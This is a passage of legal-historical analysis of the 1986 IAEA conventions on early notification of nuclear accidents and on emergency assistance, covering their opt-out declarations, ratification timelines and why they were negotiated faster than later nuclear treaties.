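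The worldwide treaty kept its original wording, and the IAEA clarified it through guidance. In January 1989 the agency issued a manual for carrying out the operational articles of both conventions. The IAEA's *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* (2012) replaced it. The newer manual also covers the procedures for the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which ranks events by severity.

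The agency's safety requirements of 2002 came closest to defining the phrase the drafters had left open. They describe a transboundary release as significant if it may cause doses or contamination abroad above international intervention levels, the levels at which authorities should act to protect people, including by restricting food and trade. This answers the Swiss objection that every country would use its own standard. The IAEA's *Criteria for Use in Preparedness and Response* (2011) then gave governments a common safety guide on emergency criteria. Its sponsors included the World Health Organization, which Switzerland had wanted the agency to work with on the problem 25 years earlier.

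None of this guidance amended Article 1. The agency's safety standards are recommendations, so a state would not break the treaty just by ignoring them, although other governments could use them to argue that its silence was unreasonable. The state that had the accident must also still estimate what dose people in another country might receive. The intervention levels help it judge whether that dose would be significant, but they do not help it predict changes in the wind that could affect the dose.

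The IAEA also widened its practice beyond the treaty. In a joint volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, three IAEA lawyers wrote that a number of events had fallen outside the scope of the two conventions, and that the IAEA's round-the-clock emergency centre now helps to co-ordinate the response to events that may have radiological consequences, whatever their cause. The centre accepts advisory messages as well as notifications, so a government can use it without first deciding that an accident meets the conditions in Article 1.

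### Weak or workable?

Peter Cameron's view was mixed. Cameron (1988), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, called the conventions a considerable achievement, but one that underlined the determination of states "not to lose control over nuclear matters at the national level". The duty to notify bears him out, since the state with the accident judges every condition and nobody can check its judgement in time. The critical appraisals that Cameron cited were one by Pierre Strohl, another writer on nuclear law, and one that he had co-written himself under the title *After Chernobyl: Has Anything Really Changed?*

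Moser was more positive, calling the conventions a considerable advance on the previous legal situation because early notification would greatly reduce the risk to other countries. But he listed only two conditions for the treaty to apply, a release and the crossing of a border. He left out radiological safety significance, the condition delegations had complained about most. His conclusion therefore depends on governments notifying whenever fallout may reach another country, which the treaty's wording does not guarantee.

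Australia had expected practice to clarify the meaning of "transboundary", but by 1998 there was no formal practice to learn from. Two IAEA officials wrote in the IAEA Bulletin that year that the notification treaty had "never needed to be formally invoked" in the twelve years since Chernobyl. This could mean that no accident had met the treaty's conditions, or that governments found it easier to share information without applying them.

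The two officials gave examples of the informal route. In 1988, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 1900 was in danger of re-entering the atmosphere, the Soviet government told the agency that it would invoke the treaty if necessary. In 1991 the agency's emergency centre collected details of an incident at the Sosnovyi Bor power plant near St Petersburg and passed them on to member states and the media, without anyone formally invoking the treaty.

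## What made the assistance convention acceptable to states that give help and states that receive it?

The Assistance Convention deals with a sensitive subject, foreign teams working at the scene of a government's own accident, but by the last afternoon of drafting Australia's expert could call the draft a settled product that needed only the special session's approval. States that expected to send teams wanted guarantees against lawsuits, taxes and unpaid bills. States that expected to receive them wanted to stay in control and were wary of exempting foreigners from their laws. The treaty gives helpers the guarantees as standard terms and leaves control with the receiving state. It also lets any state join without accepting the guarantees it likes least, and it obliges no state to send help.

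### From request to departure

A government that asks for help under Article 2 must, where practicable, give the assisting party enough information to judge what it can supply. It can also ask another country to treat casualties or take in evacuees temporarily.

A state's reply to a request for help has to cover the terms as well as the amount of help, so the two governments can settle the price before anyone travels. The United States used this rule to set a default when it ratified the convention in 1988, declaring that it would expect repayment unless it explicitly stated otherwise, according to the IAEA's status list for the end of 1996.

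Once the team arrives, the requesting state is in overall charge under Article 3, while the helper supervises its own people. The requesting state has to protect the team and its equipment and provide whatever local facilities it can. These rules apply "unless otherwise agreed", so governments may divide the work differently, but they do not have to negotiate a division during an emergency.

Article 6 protects the requesting state's secrets and, to some extent, its reputation. Foreign engineers inside a damaged plant may learn things that the requesting state would rather keep quiet. The assisting party must protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed work. It must also make every effort to co-ordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about its help.

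Under Article 7, help can be free or paid for. A state considering free help must take into account the type of accident, where it began, and the needs of developing countries and countries without nuclear facilities. If it charges, the requesting state must pay for its services and expenses promptly after receiving the claim. Except for local costs, the money must be freely transferable, which matters if the requesting state restricts payments abroad. The helping state may waive or postpone the debt at any time, and must give "due consideration" to the needs of developing countries when deciding whether to do so.

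Under Article 7, a wealthy state can consider the needs of developing countries and still charge them the full cost of its help. When Egypt ratified the convention in 1988, it tried to extend the article by declaring that states should take special account of developing countries when they consider requests for help. A country's poverty would then affect whether others decide to help it as well as what they charge. But Article 7 deals only with cost, and Egypt's reading does not bind other parties.

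Under Article 11, either side can ask to end the assistance without a notice period, so agreeing to help does not commit a state to the whole clean-up, which could last for years. Once either side asks, the two governments have to arrange a proper conclusion. The state that received help must return the helper's equipment and, if asked, decontaminate it as far as it can.

### What the helpers wanted

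The guarantees for helpers are in Articles 8 and 10, which build on the IAEA's 1984 guidelines.

Article 8 protects foreign staff from arrest, detention and legal proceedings over what they do while carrying out their duties, and exempts them from tax on that work. The requesting state cannot tax or seize their equipment. In return, the staff must respect local laws and stay out of the country's domestic affairs. The protection covers only people whom the helper has named and the requesting state has accepted, so the requesting state can refuse someone it distrusts. It does not have to give these privileges to its own citizens or permanent residents who join the foreign team.

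Article 10 deals with damage caused while the helper is at work. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting state promises four things:

- not to sue the helper, or people and companies acting for it
- to deal with claims that third parties bring against them
- to bear the cost of those claims
- to compensate the helper for staff who die or are injured, and for lost or damaged equipment other than consumables

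These promises cover harm that a person causes through carelessness, even extreme carelessness, but not through wilful misconduct.

According to the IAEA record of the final plenary, Argentina's expert objected to both Article 8 and Article 10. He accepted that a helper might be entitled to guarantees for its staff, but thought the privileges in Article 8 were quite unrealistic in an emergency. He argued that Article 10 disregarded important ethical principles. A country that had just suffered a nuclear accident would have to bear the damage from the accident, any damage the helpers did, and the helpers' own losses, while the helpers would be liable for nothing. He called the arrangement a service contract under the ordinary laws of commerce, and did not think it reasonable to turn such a contract into international law.

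His summary of Article 10 is nearly right, but it omits the exception for wilful misconduct and the provision that compensation remains available under other treaties and national law. His comparison with a service contract understates his case on liability, since a commercial contractor would normally be liable for at least some of its negligence. But a contractor also expects a profit, whereas Article 7 allows the helper to recover only its costs.

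The American expert said the United States could more easily offer assistance after an accident if states accepted all the guarantees in Articles 8 and 10. The United States would charge for its help but consider waiving the bill in line with Article 7. Since no state has to help, a requesting state that insists on the helper's liability risks getting no help, and a government with a burning reactor is in a poor position to take that risk. The argument depends on governments withholding help for fear of lawsuits. American officials believed that they would, but nobody at the final plenary cited a case.

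Sweden's expert said experience showed that time could be critical in saving lives, and that it would be very valuable for states to have already settled the rules for moving people and equipment. This was a reason to agree terms in advance whether they favoured the states giving help or those receiving it.

### How the opt-outs settled it

The drafters let states opt out of any contested article by declaration, so Argentina and the United States did not have to agree. A state can withdraw its declaration later, but the treaty does not provide for making one after joining.

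Article 8(9) lets a state decline the immunities and tax exemptions, in whole or in part. Malaysia had difficulty with these because its own laws would normally govern such matters. A state that opts out must still grant the foreign team the privileges "necessary" for its work under the article's first paragraph, which it cannot decline by declaration. It is uncertain how much the first paragraph requires of such a state. Italy declared in 1990 that it covered only the privileges listed in the later paragraphs. On that reading, a state that had declined all of those would owe the team almost nothing.

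Article 10(5) lets a state decline the four promises altogether, or keep them except where the person who caused the harm was grossly negligent. The second option meets part of Argentina's objection, because a helper loses its protection for gross negligence but not for ordinary carelessness.

Article 13(3) lets a state opt out of compulsory arbitration and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, as does the notification treaty. Indonesia's expert said his government objected because not every state had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. When Indonesia ratified in 1993, it declared that a dispute could go to arbitration or the Court only if all parties to it agreed. The Soviet Union had made much the same declaration in 1986.

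### A request to a state that has opted out

Suppose a reactor is leaking, and the government responsible (the host) asks another country (the helper) for engineers and a helicopter that can map radiation from the air. The host declined all of Article 10(2) when it joined the treaty but accepted Article 8. The helper has made no declarations.

One of the engineers misreads an instrument and advises the plant's operators to open a valve. Contaminated water runs into a river and ruins a fish farm. Two days later the helicopter crashes, killing the pilot.

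If the host had accepted Article 10(2), it could not sue the helper over the river. It would have to deal with the fish farmer's claim and pay any damages. It would also have to pay compensation for the pilot's death and for the helicopter.

Because the host opted out, the helper has none of this protection. The host may sue for the damage to the river. The farmer may sue the engineering company that employed the engineer, and the helper's government may have to cover the company's losses because it sent the company there. The pilot's family and the helicopter's owner must seek compensation from the helper's government or insurers, unless the host's law gives them a claim.

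The engineer is still safe from arrest and from a lawsuit in the host's courts, because the host accepted Article 8. But that immunity covers personnel, not the company. The helper's government might claim the immunity from foreign courts that states have under general international law, but a private company usually could not.

If the host had opted out only for gross negligence, whether the helper kept its protection would depend on how bad the engineer's mistake was. Misreading an instrument under pressure would probably not count as gross negligence, so the helper would probably keep its protection, but perhaps only after a long argument.

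A well-advised state would check the list of declarations before sending anyone to help. Because Article 2 lets it state its terms, it could then make its help conditional on the host accepting Article 10 for that mission. Getting the host's agreement could take hours or days while the reactor leaks, and the treaty was meant in large part to avoid such delay.

### Which states opted out

The IAEA listed 72 parties at the end of 1996, comprising 69 states and three international organisations. The table counts the declarations that states made when they consented to the treaty or afterwards. It omits those made only at signature, so the totals may be slightly low.

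| Provision | What the state declines | States | How far they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8(9) | Immunities and tax exemptions | 20 | 12 declined them all and 6 declined a part; the United Kingdom and the United States set conditions |
| Article 10(5) | Promises on claims and compensation | 21 | 13 declined them all and 7 only for gross negligence; the United States set a condition |
| Article 13(3) | Compulsory arbitration and the International Court of Justice | 28 | 27 declined both procedures; Iraq objected only to arbitrators appointed by outsiders |

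At least 38 of the 69 states had opted out of one or more provisions. Nine had opted out of every provision they could: Argentina, France, India, Monaco, Nicaragua, Peru, Saudi Arabia, Spain and Thailand.

The list does not divide neatly into rich helpers and poor recipients. France had one of the world's largest nuclear industries and could expect to send help, yet it used all three opt-outs when it joined in 1989. The Soviet Union, Ukraine and Belarus, which were dealing with Chernobyl itself, accepted Articles 8 and 10 in full and opted out only of compulsory dispute settlement. Malaysia, whose expert had worried about Article 8, did not opt out of it when it joined in 1987.

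The seven states that made an exception for gross negligence were Austria, China, Finland, Iraq, Italy, Pakistan and Sweden. Several of the partial opt-outs from Article 8 were about tax law. Japan kept the right to collect income tax and some local taxes from people acting for a helper, unless a tax treaty exempted them. Italy ruled out exemptions from value-added tax. The United Kingdom would exempt foreign helpers only from income tax on their salaries, and only if their government was helping for free. Without the opt-outs, these governments would have had to change their tax laws for an accident that might never happen, ask for different wording in 1986, or stay out of the convention.

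The opt-outs also let a state benefit from the guarantees without giving them. Article 10 places its obligations on the requesting state, so, on the face of the text, a country that opts out loses no protection when it is the helper. French teams working abroad might therefore enjoy protection that France would not give foreign teams at home. Under Article 13(3), a state that opts out of the dispute procedures cannot use them against others, but Articles 8 and 10 contain no such rule.

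The United States made its own reciprocity rule. It declared that if another party had opted out of either article, the United States would be released to the same extent in its dealings with that party. French helpers in the United States would then have no more protection under these paragraphs than American helpers in France. The United Kingdom did the same for Article 8. General treaty law might give other states similar reciprocity, since reservations usually work in both directions, but a declaration that the treaty itself permits is not quite the same as a reservation.

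This flexibility meant that the convention's terms were not the same for every party. American officials had wanted to settle four points before an accident happened. The treaty allows no opt-out on two of them, the direction of foreign teams and payment. It does allow opt-outs on the other two, liability and immunity, and by 1996 roughly a third of the parties had at least partly opted out of one or both. Bilateral agreements could settle the points this left open. Brazil's expert called such agreements essential to carrying out the convention and strongly supported the paragraph that encourages them.

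Saudi Arabia claimed an exemption that the treaty does not provide for. Under Article 9, states are to seek to facilitate the passage of helpers and equipment through their territory, a provision that Austria's expert had welcomed. In 1989 Saudi Arabia declared that it would not be bound to do so for countries with which it had no diplomatic relations. The treaty does not prohibit reservations, so Saudi Arabia could argue that it was free to make this one.

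Some states that joined later did not use the opt-outs. Algeria declined the same provisions as Argentina when it signed in 1987, and the IAEA's later list of declarations shows that it confirmed this when it ratified. But Liberia joined in 2024, and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 2025, without any declarations, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

### When the helper caused the accident

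Luxembourg demanded that the polluting state pay for the damage and also cover the cost of any help, and no opt-out addressed the cost of help. Luxembourg's expert found it unacceptable that a state that had caused an accident could help a country suffering from the fallout and then charge for the help.

Under Article 7, a state whose reactor contaminates farmland across the border can send decontamination crews to its neighbour and ask for repayment. The 1984 guidelines stated that the duty to reimburse did not affect any responsibility other states might have, but Article 7 has no such wording.

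No other expert answered him directly in the final plenary. The best answer in the text is that a helper considering free assistance must take into account "the place of origin" of the accident. This could be the solution the experts had found the day before to a problem Luxembourg had raised, but the minutes do not describe that solution. The requirement is a weak answer, because a state can take its own fault into account and still charge. The contaminated country can refuse the terms and ask someone else, but the state with the damaged reactor may be its nearest source of trained crews.

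There was also a practical case for leaving liability for the accident itself to other negotiations, as governments did. Help has to arrive within days, but establishing who caused an accident and what they owe can take years. If the treaty had made payment depend on fault, helpers might have argued about blame first. Luxembourg was apparently not persuaded, since it signed the Early Notification Convention on 29 September 1986 but was still not listed under the Assistance Convention ten years later.

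### An agency that is asked but not bound

In Article 5, the parties only "request" the IAEA to perform certain functions, wording that troubled Egypt's expert. These include making a first assessment of an accident and helping with radiation monitoring, emergency plans and training. A country with a large nuclear industry can do most of this itself, so uncertainty about the IAEA's help mattered most to countries without one.

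The experts made some of the agency's tasks mandatory and had the parties merely ask it to do others. Article 2(6) provides that the IAEA "shall respond" to a state's request for help by passing it on and, if asked, co-ordinating what states send. Relaying messages is cheap, but most of the tasks that the parties merely ask the agency to do are open-ended and could be expensive.

When Egypt ratified the treaty in October 1988, it declared that Article 5 should be read in light of Article 2(6), presumably so that the stronger wording of Article 2(6) would apply to Article 5. Even that reading would have guaranteed little, because Article 2(6) obliges the IAEA to make available only the resources "allocated for this purpose", and the agency's governing bodies decide how much to allocate.

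## How soon were states bound, and which ones?

The Early Notification Convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption. It then bound three states, of which only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power stations. It did not bind the United States until 1988, France until 1989 or the United Kingdom until 1990. The drafters had made it very easy for the convention to enter into force, but each state still decided for itself when to join.

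### From the Board to the signing table

On 22 September the Board of Governors commended both drafts to member states and passed them on unamended. At the special session, a committee open to all delegations spent two days on them and on six other documents. The committee spent little of its effort on the two conventions. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1987), Mexico's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said delegates had considered the conventions satisfactory from the outset, while the session's Final Document had needed many adjustments.

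Several governments still wanted more than the drafts offered. Luxembourg proposed an amendment to the Final Document on liability to foreign victims, and Austria submitted its own resolution. The Netherlands called on the IAEA's members to report voluntarily every accident that led to an off-site emergency response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). In August the Dutch expert had argued that Article 1 already covered such accidents by implication, but the call for voluntary reports suggests that his government was not sure of that.

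The conference referred these proposals to the Board and left the treaty texts alone.

At the closing meeting on 26 September, the delegates adopted the Final Document, with both conventions attached, by acclamation (without a vote). Of the IAEA's 113 members, 94 had sent delegations. Hans Blix, the Director General, told reporters that he knew of no member that opposed the treaties.

Signing began at once. The IAEA's *List of Signatories* (1986) lists 50 states for the first day, including all five nuclear-weapon states. Japan did not sign that day because its delegation did not yet have the authority. Its delegate promised that Japan would start the national procedures without delay and would meanwhile promptly inform the agency and affected states of any accident with possible effects across borders. By late 1986, Blix told the United Nations General Assembly, some 60 states had signed.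 The total eventually reached 69.

### Consent by silence

Three clauses allowed the treaty to take effect quickly. The first let a state consent by signature alone. Four days before the signing, the IAEA's *Action by States Following the Adoption of Conventions at the Special Session* (1986) told delegations that representatives whose signature was subject to ratification had to say so in a formal note, unless the document authorising them to sign already did. The agency would treat a signature without any such statement as consent.

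Argentina's expert had objected to this clause at the drafters' last meeting. He thought it would make even signing difficult, because "mere silence" would create rights and obligations, which he considered something of a novelty. The agency's instructions confirmed that silence would have this effect, but it was less of a novelty than he thought, since general treaty law already let states consent by signature if a treaty provided for it. The practical danger also turned out to be small. Fifty states signed on the first day and only Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway became bound by doing so, which means that the others had stated their conditions. Malaysia became bound the same way a year later.

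Argentina acceded in January 1990, meaning that it joined without having signed. The clause can hardly have been the whole reason, because a one-line note would have removed the difficulty.

### Why only three?

The second clause provided for entry into force thirty days after three states had consented to be bound. Argentina's expert called this small number "a worrying indication of the interests which lay behind the convention". He didn't say whose interests he meant, but presumably he feared that a few nuclear powers would write a treaty to suit themselves, bring it into force among themselves and then present it to everyone else as the established rule.

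Of the three states whose consent brought the treaty into force, Denmark and Norway had no nuclear power stations, and none had nuclear weapons. A low threshold cannot bind a government that has not consented, so Argentina could stay out until 1990 without being bound. The threshold did greatly affect when the treaty entered into force. If the drafters had required twenty consents, and governments had joined when they did, the date would have been January 1988. If they had required the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states, it would have been March 1990.

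Letting a treaty enter into force with only three parties has a drawback, however. If a treaty needs twenty, the early parties have a reason to press others to join, and its entry into force shows that a fair number of governments have accepted it. Entry into force with three parties shows very little. The Los Angeles Times reported that most countries with operating plants would observe the notification treaty voluntarily "until it formally takes effect on Oct. 27". A reader would naturally assume that those countries had a legal duty from that date. Nearly all of them had none until they ratified, so their voluntary promises had to last until then.

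The Assistance Convention has the same two clauses but took four months longer to receive its third consent, on 26 January 1987. Byelorussia and Ukraine, the two Soviet republics that the accident had hit hardest, ratified the notification treaty that day. Byelorussia's accompanying declaration covered both treaties, so one of the two republics probably supplied the third consent. The Los Angeles Times noted that many states would need new legislation for the assistance treaty, as one would expect, since it exempts foreigners from taxes and lawsuits. The need for legislation may also have slowed the notification treaty where governments put both through the same national procedure. The United States, France and Italy each joined both treaties within a single calendar year.

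### Applying a treaty before it binds

Under the third clause, Article 13, a state could declare, when it signed or later, that it would apply the convention provisionally until the treaty entered into force for that state. Van Gorkom had encouraged governments to do this when he closed the experts' meeting, and the Final Document included an appeal to signatories to do so "whenever possible". The IAEA was already planning for provisional application by 2 October, the date of its *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986).

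West Germany, Greece and Byelorussia applied the notification treaty provisionally from the day of adoption, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's database. The Netherlands did so from 27 October, though its declaration allowed for a later start if the treaty did not yet apply to any other state by then. The IAEA (1989) also printed declarations by Bulgaria and Algeria.

This made a difference for a few countries. West Germany, which had one of Europe's larger nuclear industries, ratified only in September 1989, and the Netherlands in September 1991. Without Article 13, West Germany would have had no commitment under the treaty for three years, and the Netherlands would have had none for five. The commitment is weaker than a party's, though, because under general treaty law a state can usually end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join, whereas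 a party must give a year's notice to leave the convention.

The database lists no such declaration by France, Canada or Belgium. But it also omits those made by Bulgaria and Algeria, so the other three may have made one too.

The IAEA also needed time, and formally began operating its Emergency Response System on 18 January 1989, more than two years after the treaty gave it the duty to pass on warnings.

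### When the countries with reactors joined

Under Article 2, a party has to warn every state that may be affected by an accident, including states that have not joined. After January 1987, the Soviet Union would have had to warn Sweden of any accident that might affect Sweden, whether or not Sweden was a party. The number of parties is therefore a poor measure of how much the treaty covered. The date the duty began for the countries where an accident could happen matters more. The table lists these dates, taken from Overheid.nl, for the nuclear-weapon states and a selection of other countries with large nuclear industries.

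| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded | Bound from | Full months after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 26 Sep 1986 | 23 Dec 1986 | 24 Jan 1987 | 3 |
| Sweden | 26 Sep 1986 | 27 Feb 1987 | 30 Mar 1987 | 6 |
| Japan | 6 Mar 1987 | 9 Jun 1987 | 10 Jul 1987 | 9 |
| China | 26 Sep 1986 | 10 Sep 1987 | 11 Oct 1987 | 12 |
| United States | 26 Sep 1986 | 19 Sep 1988 | 20 Oct 1988 | 24 |
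| France | 26 Sep 1986 | 6 Mar 1989 | 6 Apr 1989 | 30 |
| West Germany | 26 Sep 1986 | 14 Sep 1989 | 15 Oct 1989 | 36 |
| Canada | 26 Sep 1986 | 18 Jan 1990 | 18 Feb 1990 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 26 Sep 1986 | 9 Feb 1990 | 12 Mar 1990 | 41 |
| South Korea | Did not sign | 8 Jun 1990 | 9 Jul 1990 | 45 |
| Belgium | 26 Sep 1986 | 4 Jan 1999 | 4 Feb 1999 | 148 |

The Soviet Union, which had been slow to report Chernobyl, was the first nuclear-weapon state to accept a binding duty to report future accidents. The governments that had complained most loudly took longer to accept that duty.

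Seven governments called for a notification treaty at the Tokyo summit in May 1986. Japan was the first of them to be bound by the treaty, although it was the only one that had not signed on the first day. Italy and Britain were the last, in March 1990, almost four years after the summit.

The next table shows the number of parties at each stage. The counts for 1987, 1991 and 1996 come from tallying the dates in the Dutch database. The 1987 count also includes East Germany, which the database omits.

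| Date | Parties | Nuclear-weapon states among them | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1986 | 3 | None | Nearly every country with reactors |
| 27 October 1987 | 17 | Soviet Union, China | United States, France, West Germany, United Kingdom, Canada |
| 27 October 1991 | 61 | All five | Belgium |
| 27 October 1996 | 76 | All five | Belgium |
| March 2026 | 136 | All five | North Korea |

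After the first year, seven of the 17 parties were the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia and four Soviet allies (Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Mongolia). Four more were Nordic countries. The communist governments probably joined early partly because they had no independent parliaments to wait for. The Nordic countries had received some of the fallout, and since the 1960s had been parties to the only emergency agreement of this type with the IAEA.

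Western countries with large nuclear power programmes joined from the second year onward, and by the fifth anniversary the treaty covered nearly every country that ran nuclear power stations. That anniversary is a fairer date for the treaty's real start than October 1986, so it is reasonable to say the convention took five years rather than five months.

### Late and missing

Belgium was the conspicuous exception. Its foreign minister took a proposal on nuclear accidents to the European Community eleven days after Chernobyl, and Belgium signed on the first day, but it did not ratify until 1999. The delay mattered less than it might have, because a European Community decision of December 1987 required Belgium to alert other member states, which included all its land neighbours.

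Iran signed in 1986 and ratified in October 2000. Armenia and Lithuania, which inherited Soviet power reactors at independence, joined in 1993 and 1994. Until then the treaty did not clearly bind them. Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia avoided such a gap by declaring that they succeeded to their predecessor states' obligations from the date of independence.

The IAEA's latest status list, dated 14 November 2023, has 133 parties. Liberia, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan have joined since, which accounts for the 136 on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list. Of those 136 parties, 31 have at least one operating nuclear power plant. Only two of the 31, Belgium and Iran, are among the roughly sixty parties that have joined since October 1996, so nearly three decades of growth in membership have brought very few more power stations under the convention.

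Niger and Zimbabwe took even longer than Belgium, ratifying in 2021, about 35 years after signing. Six other signatories have never ratified: Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Holy See, North Korea, Sierra Leone and Sudan.

North Korea is the most serious absence, because it has reactors and has since tested nuclear weapons. When it signed in 1986, it declared that it would apply both conventions provisionally "in view of the urgency of the question of nuclear safety". The notification convention sets no end date for such a declaration, so North Korea may still be committed, on paper, to warning its neighbours of a reactor accident. It also declined compulsory arbitration and the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so its neighbours have no way to enforce the commitment.

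## Why did these treaties take months when related ones took years?

Norbert Pelzer, a German nuclear lawyer, wrote in the joint volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA that negotiations among as many as 62 states have very rarely ended so quickly and successfully as those of 1986. Governments have negotiated several other nuclear treaties in Vienna, mostly over years. There are six common explanations for the difference:

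- the accident frightened governments into agreeing
- the IAEA's guidelines gave the drafters a text to start from
- the new duties cost each state little
- the IAEA could host the talks and supply staff at once
- both superpowers wanted a result
- the drafters postponed the hardest questions

All six conditions were present in 1986, so we can't tell from that year alone which of them mattered. The table therefore includes negotiations in which one or more were missing. It measures each negotiation from the first meeting, or the creation of the negotiating group, to the adoption of a text, except where it gives another starting or end point.

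| Negotiation | Duration | Main dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on assistance and notification, 1982–1985 | About 30 months, to publication | Whether a treaty was necessary | Non-binding advice |
| Protection of nuclear material against theft, 1977–1979 | 24 months | Scope, and whether the European Community's nuclear body could join | Treaty, mainly on material in international transport |
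| Early notification and assistance, 1986 | 2 months | Accidents with nuclear weapons | Two treaties, in force within five months |
| Joint Protocol linking two older liability treaties, 1987–1988 | 11 months | How to link them without creating conflicting duties | Treaty, in force in 1992 |
| Reform of nuclear liability, 1990–1997 | 7 years 7 months | Who pays, and how much | Two treaties, in force in 2003 and 2015 |
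| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1992–1994 | 25 months | Scope, and what developing countries would get in return | Treaty, in force in 1996 |
| Amendment of that convention after Fukushima, 2011–2015 | 47 months from the accident | Whether to require improvements to existing plants | No amendment, non-binding declaration |

### Nearly the same text without the accident

The best available comparison is the period from 1982 to 1985, when many of the same governments discussed nearly the same provisions at the same organisation but published them only as advice. As late as May 1985, the US State Department expected no worldwide convention on assistance soon, but the General Conference adopted one sixteen months later.

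Two things besides the accident had also changed in between. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985, and an earlier Soviet leader might have refused what he proposed in May 1986. The notification guidelines were also new. But by April 1986 neither change had produced a treaty proposal that governments were willing to negotiate. Within four weeks of the accident, governments had ordered two drafts.

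The treaties probably moved faster because Chernobyl's fallout landed abroad. Three Mile Island in 1979 was a shock too, but its effects stayed in Pennsylvania, and it led only to guidelines. Three IAEA lawyers, writing in the same volume as Pelzer, pointed out that a power station, unlike a ship or an aircraft, stays in one country, so governments had long treated its safety as a national matter. That position became hard to defend once fallout from Chernobyl had crossed borders.

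Fallout abroad had not always been enough to produce a treaty, however. In October 1957 a fire at Windscale, a British site that made plutonium for weapons, spread radioactive iodine across England and into continental Europe. The IAEA was three months old, the public knew little about the release, and no treaty on warning followed.

The 1986 conventions were adopted unusually fast, even for a response to a disaster. Accidents in other industries took years to lead to binding rules. The tanker Torrey Canyon spilled its oil off Cornwall in March 1967, and governments adopted treaties on oil pollution at sea in November 1969. A chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin in 1976, and the European Community adopted its directive on major industrial accidents in 1982.

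The shock of Chernobyl also can't explain why some of the treaties that followed took so much longer than others. The accident prompted both the notification treaty, which took two months to negotiate, and the reform of liability, which took more than seven years. The difference must be partly due to their subjects.

### A prepared text and a host

The negotiators of the treaty on protecting nuclear material also had a prepared text and the IAEA as host. The IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1982) collects the records of those talks. The agency had already published recommendations on guarding nuclear material when its General Conference called for more co-operation in September 1975. The Director General circulated a draft treaty in June 1977, and governments began negotiating that October.

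Representatives of 58 states and the European Atomic Energy Community then needed two years to negotiate the treaty. The draft of June 1977 covered facilities as well as material and transport, but the treaty of October 1979 is mainly about material in international transport and leaves out the protection of facilities against sabotage. The General Conference had mentioned terrorism and hijacking among its reasons for concern, but no single theft or attack had forced governments to act by a particular date.

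The Convention on Nuclear Safety also started from prepared material. According to Jankowitsch and Flakus, in *International convention on nuclear safety*, the experts based its main obligations on a draft IAEA document on the fundamentals of reactor safety. The experts first met in May 1992 and did not agree until their fourth meeting, a year later, that the treaty should cover only civil nuclear power plants.

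The drafters could turn many paragraphs of the 1984 and 1985 guidelines into treaty articles with little change, because the guidelines described what one government should do for another. Safety principles are much harder to put into a treaty because they mostly cover how engineers and regulators should do their work.

Pelzer gave an example from the revision of the physical protection convention, which governments completed in 2005. Experts had compiled a list of technical principles, and the negotiators agreed not to change its wording. Most delegations wanted the parties to "apply" the principles, while a minority wanted them only to "be guided by" them or "have regard to" them. The negotiators settled on "apply insofar as is reasonable and practicable".

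The IAEA hosted or co-hosted every negotiation in the table, so its presence can't explain why some took longer than others. It may still have been necessary in 1986. Without a standing organisation, governments would first have had to agree on who would convene them, where they would meet, and who would prepare a draft.

### Days at the table

The slower treaties took more days of meetings, but not vastly more. In 1986 the experts met for 26 days and the special session lasted another three. Governments negotiated the physical protection convention in four main sessions between 1977 and 1979, totalling about 45 days, plus two rounds of informal consultations. The safety convention took seven meetings of experts and a four-day conference, or 39 days in total if all seven meetings lasted five days, as the first and last did.

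So the slower treaties took about one and a half times as many days of negotiation but more than ten times as many calendar months. Most of the extra time passed between sessions, while officials studied the drafts and ministries argued about them.

The 1986 drafters avoided these gaps by finishing in a single session. They had a September deadline, and their governments could change instructions overnight. It also helped that the governments were not discussing how to regulate their own reactors, because a new rule on running them would have needed comments from regulators and power companies, and perhaps a budget.

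### What the duties cost

Most of the duties in the 1986 treaties required little of states, and the drafters weakened at least one of them during the meeting. In the IAEA's working draft of the assistance treaty, a state that received a request "shall use its best endeavours" to provide help promptly, within the limits of its capability. Hans Blix, its Director General, told the experts when he opened the meeting that this was a "bona fide obligation" but did "not go very far", yet they still removed it.

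Pelzer also criticised the notification treaty, which he thought created obligations "for the willing only", who would probably warn their neighbours anyway. In his view, the Soviet Union would probably not have reported Chernobyl even if the treaty had been in force, because it claimed that no harmful release had crossed its borders and the treaty would have let it decide whether that was so. He may underestimate how hard that silence would have been to defend once Sweden had measured the fallout. Still, a government could sign the treaty without expecting to change much of what it did.

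The safety convention was more demanding. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each party to review its existing plants as soon as possible, urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements, and plan the closure of any plant it cannot upgrade. Each party must also keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy.

The burden of complying was uneven. Heltemes (1994) reported on the last drafting meeting to his colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Open Ended Working Group (OEWG) Meeting Seven on an International Nuclear Convention*. He believed that American plants already complied with the draft and that the United States would not have to change its regulations, practices or plant designs. The burden presumably fell most heavily on countries with older Soviet-designed reactors.

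Negotiators therefore disputed the terms of entry into force. The 1986 conventions had needed only three consents. In 1994 the Americans wanted ratification by about twenty countries with nuclear plants, two thirds of the total, so that at least some former Soviet and developing countries would be among them. Otherwise, Heltemes explained, the parties would pay for the convention without getting some of its expected benefit. The draft required fifteen, in square brackets to mark the disagreement, and the adopted text requires seventeen.

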